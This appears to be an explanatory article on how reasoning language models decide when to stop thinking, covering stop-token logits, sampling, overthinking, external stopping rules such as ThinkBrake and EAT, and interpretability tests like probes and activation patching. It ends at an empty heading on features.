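# Can interpretability explain and control when a reasoning model stops thinking?

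## What happens when a reasoning model stops thinking?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the design widely known. Developers usually build such a model in two steps. The model first learns to imitate worked examples of reasoning, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers that a program can check. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant recipe.

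A reasoning model can produce thousands of words of reasoning before it begins its answer. Stopping too late wastes time and money, and sometimes loses a correct answer that stopping earlier would have produced, while stopping too early can leave the problem unfinished. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, may offer a way to find out what makes a model stop and to control when it does. Outside researchers can inspect those computations only if the developer has released the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Most of the evidence therefore comes from "open-weight" models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, working on mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

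### A trace, a stop token and an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of them all. A token whose logit is one point higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model.

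Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit, and sampling, which draws one at random according to the probabilities. Operators usually adjust the sampling. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 before the softmax makes the leading token more likely. A "top-p" setting of 0.95 limits sampling to the smallest group of leading tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

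A reasoning model outputs its reasoning and its answer as a single sequence of tokens. *ESTAR* (2026) describes the usual layout as an opening marker, the reasoning trace, a stop token and the conclusion. The stop token is a special entry in the vocabulary, in many models a closing "think" tag. Some models mark the switch differently, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which moves from an "analysis" channel to a "final" one. After the switch, the same network keeps producing tokens in the same way, with the whole trace still in its input, and training has made an answer likely to come next.

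### One choice among thousands

In a natural stop, the model itself generates the stop token, so the generating software needs no clock or separate module. The stop token has a logit at every position in the trace, just as "Wait" or a comma does, and thinking ends at the first position where the software picks it. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that six open-weight models averaged 3,678 thinking tokens per problem on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, and 13,121 on AIME, a harder American school competition. An average AIME trace could therefore have ended at any of about 13,000 positions.

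At most points in its reasoning, such as the middle of a word or an equation, a model is very unlikely to stop. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) reports that at sentence boundaries, the stop token often ranks among the ten most likely next tokens, but below words such as "wait", "or" and "but".

The stop margin measures how narrowly it loses. It is the stop token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. A negative margin means that some other token leads; at zero or above, the stop token is the top choice. Suppose that at the end of a sentence "Wait" has a logit of 14, "So" has 12, the stop token has 11, and everything else is negligible. The margin is 11 − 14 = −3. The softmax then gives these probabilities:

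| Token | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 14 | 84.4% | 95.9% |
| "So" | 12 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| Stop token | 11 | 4.2% | 0.6% |

Greedy decoding never stops here, however often the situation recurs, because "Wait" always leads. Sampling at temperature 1 stops about once in 24 tries. If a trace passes 20 points like this one, the chance that it ends at one of them is 1 − 0.958^20, or about 58%. Two runs with identical logits could therefore differ greatly in length, and the only cause would be the random draw. (Real traces are less tidy, since every "Wait" changes the text on which the next choice depends.)

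The margin determines the ratio of the stop token's probability to that of its strongest rival, here e^−3, or about one to twenty. The probability of a stop also depends on the other tokens. With a margin of zero, it is 50% if there is one rival and 9% if there are ten equally strong ones.

Sampling settings matter at least as much. The example assumes temperature 1 and no top-p cut-off, the settings Guan and colleagues used for GPT-OSS-20B. They ran their other five models at temperature 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Under those settings, "Wait" alone would hold at least 95% of the probability, so the software would discard the stop token and the chance of a stop at these 20 points would fall from 58% to zero.

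Chance also affects the stopping point earlier in the trace, through the words that are sampled, so the same model can give responses of different lengths to the same question. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) drew ten responses to each question from two small models with 1.5 billion parameters and ranked them by length. For more than 60% of the questions, the shortest response was already correct.

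Changing how tokens are chosen can considerably change when a model stops thinking, without any change to the network. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) replaced ordinary sampling with a search that kept four candidate traces and ranked them by the average log-probability of all their tokens. On 100 MATH500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter model then averaged 2,213 thinking tokens instead of 3,126, and its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%. The stop token that closed a good short trace sometimes had a low probability as a next token, so ordinary sampling would often have picked another token instead. They conclude that the models implicitly know when to stop. A more cautious reading is that traces with a high overall probability tend to be both short and correct, which leaves open what inside the network makes them so.

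### Where the logits come from

Reasoning models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of similar layers. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through the layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at the current position. Both add their results to the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the current position into logits. The numbers computed along the way are the network's activations, and anything inside the model that causes a natural stop must act through them.

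Researchers study activations with a few basic tools. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from the activations. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, fitted a linear regression on traces from 600 mathematics problems to estimate, at each paragraph break, how much of the trace remained before the stop token. Attribution divides an output, such as the stop token's logit, among the internal parts that contributed to it. Ablation removes or zeroes a part to see what changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run or position into another to test whether they have a causal effect. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour. Researchers use many of these methods to look for features, which are directions in activation space that are each meant to match one recognisable concept.

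### Stops from outside

Software can also end thinking by inserting the stop token or cutting off the trace. In such a forced stop, the stop token's logit may have been far below the highest logit.

The simplest reason a model stops thinking is a token limit. In *budget forcing*, as *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the software appends the end marker once the trace exceeds a set number of tokens. The same technique can also prolong thinking that would otherwise have ended, by appending "Wait". Some operators make the stop less abrupt. In the experiments of *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), the software added a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that the thinking budget had run out. The model then had up to 1,024 tokens for its answer.

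A stopping rule is a procedure outside the model that monitors the trace and, unlike a limit, uses what the trace contains to determine when to force a stop. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides such rules into four parts. The first picks the positions at which to check, the second takes a measurement there, the third turns the measurement into a decision, and the fourth inserts the text that ends the trace. The measurement may be a trial answer, the model's confidence in its next words or a reading from its activations.

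*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule based on the shortfall, which is the stop margin with its sign reversed, divided by the temperature. The rule checks the shortfall at sentence boundaries and inserts the stop token when it drops to a threshold, set at 0.1 for the Qwen3 models. At that threshold, the stop token is at least 90% as likely as its strongest rival. In the worked example at temperature 1, the shortfall is 3, so the rule would let the model continue.

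An operator can also decide before generation starts whether the model should think about a question at all, which Guan and colleagues call routing. If the model skips thinking, there is no reasoning trace to stop.

Explaining a particular stop therefore starts with establishing whether the model sampled the token or it was forced. A natural stop results from the network's activations and the random draw. When a counter or threshold forces the stop, the network's logits may have favoured continuing, and the model may keep deriving and correcting in the space meant for the answer. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) is named after this problem. Forced stops are still useful for measurement. Researchers can pause a run, force an answer from a copy of the text so far and let the original continue, which shows what the model would have answered at each stage.

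### Thinking too long and stopping too soon

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it stops improving the answer. Guan and colleagues measured it by cutting each reasoning trace roughly every 256 tokens and forcing the model to answer 16 times at each cut. They then found the earliest cut with the highest share of correct answers. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, and accuracy at the natural end of the trace was 9.03 percentage points lower than at the peak.

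Both numbers are probably somewhat too high, because the peak is the best of many noisy measurements and so partly reflects luck. With only 4 of the 16 answers at each cut, the estimates were higher, at 74.7% and 11.07 points. They fell steadily as more answers were included, and may not have levelled off at 16. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) uses a different definition and reports a smaller amount. Across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the trial answer first matched the model's final answer, whether or not that answer was right. A first match is a loose criterion, because the answer can still change and change back.

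*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *verbose* overthinking, where the model keeps a correct answer but wastes tokens by writing more, from *harmful* overthinking, where it reaches a correct answer but ends on a wrong one. In tests mainly of models that take images as well as text, harmful overthinking occurred on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers. Lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation for the early correct answers, because they should have made harmful overthinking at least as common on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest.

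The share of tokens that come after the peak is a poor predictor of how much accuracy is lost. In Guan and colleagues' data, MATH500 had the largest share, 78.8%, but lost only 1.83 points of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, the share was 61.4% and the loss was 16.98 points. Chance also affects this share. Two traces from the same model on the same question differed by about 20 percentage points on average.

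The opposite failure is stopping too soon, when more thinking would have helped but the model stops before its trace contains enough for a reliable answer. Su and colleagues (2025) saw signs of both failures in two small models, which gave overlong responses to easy questions and responses to some hard ones that were shorter than the problem seemed to need. Shojaee and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Hu and colleagues, found that as problems became more complex, models at first reasoned more and eventually less, even with enough of the token budget available. Much stronger models do not, on average, fail by being brief. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mathematical problems, most of them unsolved. Failed attempts on this benchmark were longer than successful ones, at 82,400 tokens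 against 43,800 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63,000 against 24,700 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

An average can hide individual attempts that ended too soon, and the benchmark's creators mention models giving up early. But a short failed attempt does not prove that a longer one would have succeeded. GPT 5.6 Sol Max found new solutions to six of the unsolved problems, but to find out whether the other models would have solved them with more thinking, someone would have to make those models continue.

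Token limits make the comparison easier because a researcher can raise the limit. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) did so for two small models on problems that they did not solve right away. As the budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, the share that Ministral-3 solved rose from 0% to 79%, which shows that the short limit had cut it off too soon. Gemma-4 stayed at 10–12% throughout. The right place to stop therefore depends on the model as well as the problem, and current models do not find it reliably. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on easy and hard questions, and none avoided both stopping too soon and thinking too long.

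## Why is the reason for a stop hard to see?

The reason a reasoning model stopped is much harder to find than the place where it stopped. The text of the trace shows the place, and anyone with the model's parameters can compute the stop token's logit there. Hu and colleagues describe reasoning models as still largely "black boxes" and list the root causes of overthinking among the open questions. The difficulty begins with how developers train these models.

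### Training rewards the answer

In the imitation stage, the model learns from worked examples one token at a time. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) gives the training loss at each position in terms of p, the probability of the stop token, and q, the probability of the example's next token if the model does not stop. Wherever the example continues, the loss is −log(1 − p) − log q. The first term pushes p down, and the second trains the model to predict which token to write instead. At the end of the trace, the loss is −log p, which pushes p up.

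A worked example with 3,000 reasoning tokens trains the network to continue 3,000 times and to stop once. No label identifies what made that the right place to stop, such as a finished check or a settled answer, so the network can fit the examples with any cue that tends to come before the stop token.

Reinforcement learning is no more specific. In the usual method, as Huang and colleagues describe it, a program gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, the model writes a group of responses to the same question. Each response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

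GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training makes the stop token of a correct response more likely along with every other token, including those in detours. A response that stopped as soon as it had the answer gets the same reward as one that rechecked the answer for another 4,000 tokens. GRPO also averages over the tokens in each response, so each token of a long wrong response is penalized less than each token of a short wrong one. This alone could encourage long traces on hard questions.

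Huang and colleagues conclude that this kind of reward favours redundancy over the risk of error. Some developers also penalise length, which encourages the model to stop sooner but does not determine which cue it uses to stop.

### The trace rarely contains a reason

A model does not reliably stop thinking once it has written down the answer, so the reason for a stop can be hard to find in the trace, even though the trace is in ordinary language and often includes remarks on progress. Huang and colleagues split responses to MATH500 problems into steps and looked for the first step that contained the correct answer. For all three models they tested, superfluous steps followed in more than half of the samples. In one case, the model derived the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

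Trial answers show a similar pattern. In *Concise-9B* (2026), the trial answer reached its settling point, after which it no longer changed, before the end of the trace in 88% of cases on one set of problems and 83% on another.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) reports a more extreme separation between concluding and stopping in pruned models. Pruning sets some of a network's parameters to zero so that it takes less compute to run. With 60% of the parameters removed, many traces ran to the 16,384-token limit. About 40% of those unfinished traces already contained the correct answer, introduced by a phrase such as "thus the answer". The answer typically appeared 12–13% of the way through the trace. Pruning damages a network, so these rates do not apply to intact models, but they show that a model can write a correct conclusion and fail to stop.

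A trace can also give the wrong reason for stopping. Hu and colleagues call it unfaithfulness when the written reasoning and the internal computation diverge. For example, a model might write that it has checked the result twice and can now answer, while the stop token's logit depends mainly on something else, such as the length of the trace. Even real checking may have little influence. Kang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Hu and colleagues, found that reflection during a response mostly confirms the answer and rarely changes it.

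### What commercial models hide

With an open-weight model, a researcher can at least compare the text with the activations. Users usually reach a commercial model through an API, and the provider chooses what the API returns. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the only closed model whose API exposed the full reasoning trace. That model is now several generations old, and providers can change what they expose with any release.

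If the provider withholds the trace, outsiders cannot see where the thinking ended. If it supplies the trace but not the logits or activations, they can see the stop but cannot measure what produced it. Song and colleagues list hidden reasoning and closed APIs among the limitations of ThinkBrake because it needs both a visible stop token and access to the logits.

Wang and colleagues found a partial way around this. They had a small open 4-billion-parameter model read Claude's trace as it arrived and estimate when Claude could have answered. On three AIME problems, stopping at that point would have saved at least a minute each. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did the same for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Such a proxy can save time and money, but it only measures how a different network responds to the text. Nothing inside the proxy affected when Claude stopped, so examining it cannot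 reveal what made Claude stop.

### Following the stop token's rank

When the logits are available, researchers can follow the stop token through the whole trace. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SyncThink*, recorded its rank, meaning its place in the vocabulary when all tokens are sorted by logit. They studied three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and they distinguish four phases:

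| Phase | What the model is writing | Rank of the stop token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A restatement of the problem | Falls below 10,000th place |
| 2 | A first approach | Recovers to about 1,000th |
| 3 | Repeated reasoning and checking | Moves between about 100th and 1,000th |
| 4 | The conclusion | Climbs steadily to first |

In the third phase, the stop token tends to move up the list when the model completes a sub-step and back down when it starts to check or backtrack. Li and colleagues cut traces short at different points on BBH, a set of hard logic and planning tasks. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% of the trace, but the stop token's median rank was still around 1,000 at that point, a gap they call "cognitive lag".

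The median rank of 1,000 probably reflects grammar as well as readiness to stop, because most positions in a trace are in the middle of a sentence. At sentence boundaries, *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* often found the stop token among the ten most likely tokens.

The 60% mark also depends on the task. In Li and colleagues' results, cutting the reasoning at 75% of its length lowered the three models' accuracy by 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

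SyncThink's stopping rule combines the rank with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. Entropy is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token is certain and grows as the alternatives become more even. The software forces a stop at token t if

rank of the stop token ≤ t × e^(−0.8H).

At token 500, the rule allows the stop token to rank as low as 500th if the entropy is zero, but only about 100th if the entropy is 2 and about 20th if it is 4. The rule is therefore stricter when the model is uncertain about its next word, and it loosens as the trace gets longer, up to a cap.

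On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rule cut the average response over four benchmarks from 2,141 tokens to about 670, and average accuracy rose from 61.2% to 62.0%. All of that gain came from GPQA, where accuracy rose from 30.3% to 38.4%. Accuracy fell on the other three benchmarks, by up to 2.8 points. Full responses on GPQA averaged 5,444 tokens under a limit of 8,192, so some probably reached the limit before giving an answer.

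The rule also depends partly on how many tokens the model has generated. When the entropy is close to zero, the permitted rank reaches 1,000 at token 1,000, and by then a stop token at its usual mid-trace rank would qualify. A stop under this rule may be due as much to the length of the trace as to any change in the model.

Li and colleagues also argue that the stop token is an "information bottleneck" that condenses the reasoning for use in the answer. Part of their evidence comes from attention, the weights with which the model draws on earlier positions. In the later layers, attention concentrates on the stop token rather than on the reasoning before it. They also computed saliency, which multiplies each attention weight by a gradient to estimate how much it matters to the output. By this measure, little information passed directly from the reasoning to the answer, and most went through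 the stop token.

The main attention and saliency results each come from a single problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic questions. The paper mentions similar patterns in other models and datasets but does not report how often they occur. Models also attend heavily to certain "sink" tokens, which helps keep their internal state stable. Li and colleagues regard the stop token as a kind of sink, so the attention it receives does not show how much of the reasoning it carries. Even if the stop token were firmly established as a bottleneck, that would explain how the model uses its trace after stopping, but not why it stopped at that point.

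### How close is the stop token to winning?

ThinkBrake avoids the grammar problem by checking only at sentence boundaries, where it compares the stop token with the most likely other token, not with the whole vocabulary. The shortfall it measures equals the difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities.

Under greedy decoding, the rule is equivalent to adding a bonus to the stop token's logit at each sentence boundary. The bonus is the threshold times the temperature, so with a threshold of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.6, it is only 0.06.

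Song and colleagues also tried a version of the rule that subtracted one probability from the other. It scored 30–35% on the two AIME sets, against 62–67% for the original rule. The likely reason is that subtraction can make two tokens look nearly tied when the model is uncertain and both probabilities are low. Suppose the leading token has a probability of 3%, the stop token has 1%, and the rest is spread over many others. The difference is only two percentage points, but the leading token is three times as likely, so the log difference is 1.1, far above the threshold of 0.1.

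A narrow margin can still be misleading. With ThinkBrake, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 77.1% to 67.2% on AIME 2024 and from 76.2% to 62.8% on AIME 2025. Song and colleagues argue that the drop came from faulty reasoning after the solution but before the stop, rather than from stopping too early. On AIME 2024, ThinkBrake stopped after 12,830 tokens on average, whereas an oracle that chose the best sentence boundary in hindsight stopped after 11,261.

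That explanation seems incomplete. The unmodified model thought even longer and scored higher, so the rule must have cut off some traces that would have reached a correct answer. The rule's average stopping point was later than the oracle's, but an average can easily hide stops that came too soon. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can end thinking when the model is confidently wrong.

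The same margin can also mean different things in different models. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the best threshold was 2.5, which lets the model stop even when the stop token is about a twelfth as likely as the competing token.

### Do models implicitly know when to stop?

Huang and colleagues claim that reasoning models have an implicit sense of when to stop, which ordinary sampling hides. They base this on a search over whole traces. At each step, the search extends each of its four traces by the eight most likely next tokens, then keeps the four of the 32 candidates with the highest average log-probability. If the stop token is among a trace's eight options, the search treats that trace as finished.

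Accepting stops so readily would shorten responses even if the model had no sense of when to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore ran the same search but ranked candidates only by the probability of their latest token. Traces shortened further, to 1,712 thinking tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%, below the 84% from ordinary sampling. When they accepted the stop token only if it was in the top half of the eight options, accuracy rose to 89%, which suggests that many of the lower-ranked stops had been premature. With the original ranking, accuracy was 91–92% with or without this requirement.

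As the original search widened, the stop token consistently ranked first among a trace's options as soon as it appeared. All the options for one trace share the same earlier tokens, so ranking them by average log-probability gives the same order as ranking them by next-token probability. A stop token that ranked first was therefore the most likely next token, with a positive stop margin.

Huang and colleagues attribute the missed short traces to stop tokens with a low next-token probability. But their ranking result supports at least as strongly the explanation that ordinary sampling often fails to reach the traces on which the stop token would rank first.

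Some of the saving also comes from the search procedure. Huang and colleagues' search accepts a stop at once, whereas ordinary beam search keeps the same number of traces but can discard one that has reached the stop token. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses averaged 2,972 tokens with their search and 4,472 with beam search. Accepting the stop at once acts like an external stopping rule, so the shorter traces are not purely evidence of information in the model about when to stop.

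The experiments on pruned models also suggest that whether a model stops depends on the trace it has written. Nguyen and colleagues fed the original models' traces through the pruned versions and measured the stop token's probability at the original stopping point. With 60% of its parameters removed, a 7-billion-parameter model still gave the stop token a probability of at least 92%. When the same pruned model wrote its own traces, it failed to stop in 16.8% of attempts at MATH500 problems that the original had solved, and it often fell into loops. It could still identify a good stopping point, but its own traces did not always reach one. With 70% removed, the stop token's probability on the original traces fell to about 4%, so heavier pruning damaged the ability to identify a stopping point as well.

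Brown and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a general sense of when to stop. They took 498 traces that Qwen3-4B wrote for MATH500 and forced trial answers at 17,899 positions. They then tested whether the stop token's probability predicted that the current trial answer and all later ones would be correct. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random position with a lasting correct answer gets a higher score than a random position without one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

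| Score | All positions | Positions with the same token count | Same token count and answer already correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop token's probability, original model | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of tokens so far | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Stop token's probability, after training | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

In the original model, the stop token's probability was a worse guide than counting tokens. This suggests that the implicit signal is weak or absent on ordinary traces. It does not directly contradict Huang and colleagues, who examined traces that a search had selected for high overall probability.

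ThinkBrake nevertheless reduced the same model's thinking by an average of 18.7% across six benchmarks, without lowering average accuracy. The AUROC covers all positions, including the many where the stop token has almost no chance, whereas ThinkBrake acts only where the stop token is nearly as likely as the most likely other token. Many traces also continue long after the answer has settled, so even a rule based on a weak signal will often do no harm if it stops late.

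Brown and colleagues then trained the model on an explicit criterion for stopping (last row of the table). It learned to stop at positions where its trial answer had settled and to continue at earlier ones, while training kept its other predictions close to the original model's. One training run took about 56 minutes on a single processor. After training, the stop token's probability became a good predictor of whether a correct answer would last.

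The weak signal in the original model therefore results at least partly from its training. But even in the retrained model, the score could depend on several cues. Brown and colleagues leave testing the score's causal role by intervening on it to future work.

### Testing the answer instead of the stop

At each paragraph break, Wang and colleagues' method, EAT, appends a stop token to a copy of the trace, usually followed by the words "Final answer:", and measures the entropy of the next token. It does not use the stop token's own probability. If two possible first tokens of the answer each have half the probability, the entropy is 0.69; if one of them has 99%, it is 0.06. Each check takes about as much compute as generating one extra token, far less than writing out a complete trial answer.

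Entropy usually falls as the model reasons and then levels off at about the point where accuracy stops improving. The stopping rule looks for this levelling off. It keeps a running mean M and a running variance V, and updates both with each new entropy value E:

M ← 0.8M + 0.2E

V ← 0.8V + 0.2(E − M)²

With these weights, the variance mostly reflects the last five or so checks. When the variance drops below a threshold, the software ends the thinking. On MATH500 and AIME 2025, this rule used 12–22% fewer tokens than a fixed limit without reducing accuracy.

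The method works less well when the model cannot solve the problem. On many GPQA-Diamond questions of this kind, the entropy never settled and the model used its whole budget of 10,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore report their main GPQA results only for questions that the model eventually answered reliably. They also expect the signal to be weaker for tasks with long outputs, such as code, because the first token reveals little about the rest.

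Unlike rank or margin, EAT uses entropy to estimate how certain the model would be about how to start its answer if its thinking ended now. This entropy can stay low for thousands of tokens while the stop token remains far less likely than other tokens. A stable value means the model is probably ready to answer, but it does not explain why the model keeps thinking or why it eventually stops.

### One number, many possible causes

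Rank and margin have a similar limitation, even though they measure the stop token directly. Suppose a model writes "So the total is 42" and the stop margin rises from −3 to 0.5. The network may have computed that its answer has settled, or it may have learned that sentences beginning "So the total is" often come just before a stop. The length of the trace or the end of a check could also contribute. All these influences affect the same logits, and the margin shows only their combined effect.

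A model that stops because it has settled on an answer should still stop sensibly if it words its conclusion differently. But if it stops because it has written a particular concluding phrase, it may continue when the phrase is missing and stop too soon when the phrase appears halfway through a problem. Telling which is true requires an experiment that changes one candidate cause, in the text or inside the network, while holding the others fixed.

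## What would an interpretability tool have to show?

A tool could show whether a model generally stops because its answer has settled or because it has written a concluding phrase, yet fail to explain a particular stop. Another tool could let an operator change when the model stops without explaining why it stops. Transparency, traceability and control therefore need separate tests.

### Three tests

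A stop is transparent if people can see what causes it. It is traceable if someone can reconstruct how that particular stop came about, and controllable if an operator can change it on purpose and predict the result.

An exact replay can only make a stop traceable. An operator who stores the text, model version, sampling settings and random draws can later show, for example, that a stop was natural, came at token 3,412 and had a stop margin of 0.5. This record may help an organisation with a legal duty to account for its decisions, but it does not explain why the margin was 0.5 or how to change it.

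Steering can provide control without transparency, since it might shorten traces by a predictable amount even if nobody knows what the added direction represents. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call this a control handle in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. It does not show that the model uses the direction in its own computation. Transparency can also exist alone. Even if researchers established that a model stops after completing a check, a company that deletes its traces could not reconstruct last week's stops, and a customer using an API could not alter the check.

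Joshi and colleagues match three kinds of claim to the evidence they need. Observation can show that an activation tends to accompany stopping. An intervention can show that changing the activation changes how often the model stops. A claim about a single case needs counterfactual evidence of whether that trace would have stopped at the same point if the activation had been different and everything else the same. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

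For a sampled stop, "everything else" includes the random draw. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and ends the trace if the number is below the stop token's probability. If that probability was 30%, and removing one cause would have lowered it to 20%, then draws below 0.2 would have ended the trace either way, while draws between 0.2 and 0.3 would have ended it only with the cause present. The cause therefore made the difference in a third of these stops, but identifying which ones requires a record of the draws.

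### Five claims about the same moment

Near the end of a trace, several things tend to become true at about the same time, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Claim | How to check it | What may still be the case |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is settled | Force trial answers here and at later points, and see whether they all agree | The answer is wrong |
| The answer is correct | Compare the trial answer with the known solution | The model will change it |
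| The model is about to write an answer | See whether a candidate answer appears in the next few tokens | The model will reject that candidate |
| The model is about to stop | See whether the stop token follows within a set number of tokens | No answer has settled |
| This internal state caused the stop | Change the state, hold the rest fixed and see whether the model still stops | The state has nothing to do with the answer |

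A probe trained to tell late positions from early ones could pick up any of the first four. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) introduced emission-controlled probing, which addresses one such confusion, between a settled answer and a candidate the model is about to mention. Only the claim about a cause requires an intervention on the network.

### Probes

Raw accuracy is a poor measure of how well a probe predicts stops, because stops are so rare. In a trace of 3,000 tokens, a classifier that always predicts "continue" is right 99.97% of the time. A useful probe has to beat simple baselines, such as the number of tokens so far or the stop token's own probability, on a measure that accounts for false alarms.

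It also has to show that its score comes from the activations rather than from its own capacity to memorise. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A small neural network scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The linear probe's accuracy on the real task was therefore much better evidence about ELMo.

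The easiest thing for a stop probe to memorise is probably the position in the trace. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a reasoning trace will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier positions. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so a probe trained on them can exploit only position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. A stop probe that beat the same control would be using information other than position.

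One weakness of control tasks is that they assume the activations cannot contain the random labels, so any success must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. A high control score may therefore be partly due to the model, so selectivity works best alongside other checks.

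One requirement is that the tool be tested on new kinds of task. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, reports that probes for politically sensitive content could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on shuffled labels. When Frank held out a whole category of content from training, the real probes kept 91–100% accuracy on it, while the shuffled-label probes fell to chance.

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that the information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, another early language model, uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. Probes could detect where phrases began and ended with 83–85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to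 62%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT relied on the information.

Later work found that the removal method was too destructive. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three properties, and in two cases removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. For grammatical relations between words, the original method removed 779 directions and left word prediction accuracy at 9%. Mean projection, which removes one direction per category, removed only 41 and left accuracy at 79%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%. BERT still relied on grammatical relations, but far less than the original drop had suggested.

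### Attribution, ablation and patching

Attribution that counts only direct contributions to the stop token's logit can miss an early component that acts through later ones. In Frank's study of how models refuse requests, for example, one attention head in Qwen3-8B supplied less than 1% of the direct attribution and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads. Yet patching identified it as the strongest trigger among ten candidates, and knocking it out weakened five of the six later heads Frank examined.

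A confirmed internal effect may still leave behaviour unchanged. In Phi-4-mini, a smaller model, ablating the corresponding head left refusals at 30 out of 30. They fell to 18 only when Frank intervened on 26 heads together. A study of stopping therefore has to end by measuring whether the model stops.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why patching must go in both directions. Applying the method to stops requires two runs with similar traces, one where the model stops and one where it continues. If copying an activation from the stopping run into the continuing run makes the model stop, that activation is sufficient in this setting. If replacing it in the stopping run with the corresponding activation from the continuing run prevents the stop, it is necessary.

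Adding a condition and removing it can give different results. Suppose a model stops only when its answer has settled and it has reached the end of a sentence. Removing either condition prevents the stop, but adding just one does not produce it. If instead either a settled answer or a long trace is enough to stop the model, adding either one produces a stop, but removing one has no effect while the other remains. An experiment that only adds conditions or only removes them would miss causes in one of these cases.

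Networks can also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which researchers ablated an important component and other components made up about 70% of its lost contribution. A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant. Results from such experiments also apply only to the kinds of prompts tested, so a cause found in algebra problems may not be a cause in medical questions.

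### Features

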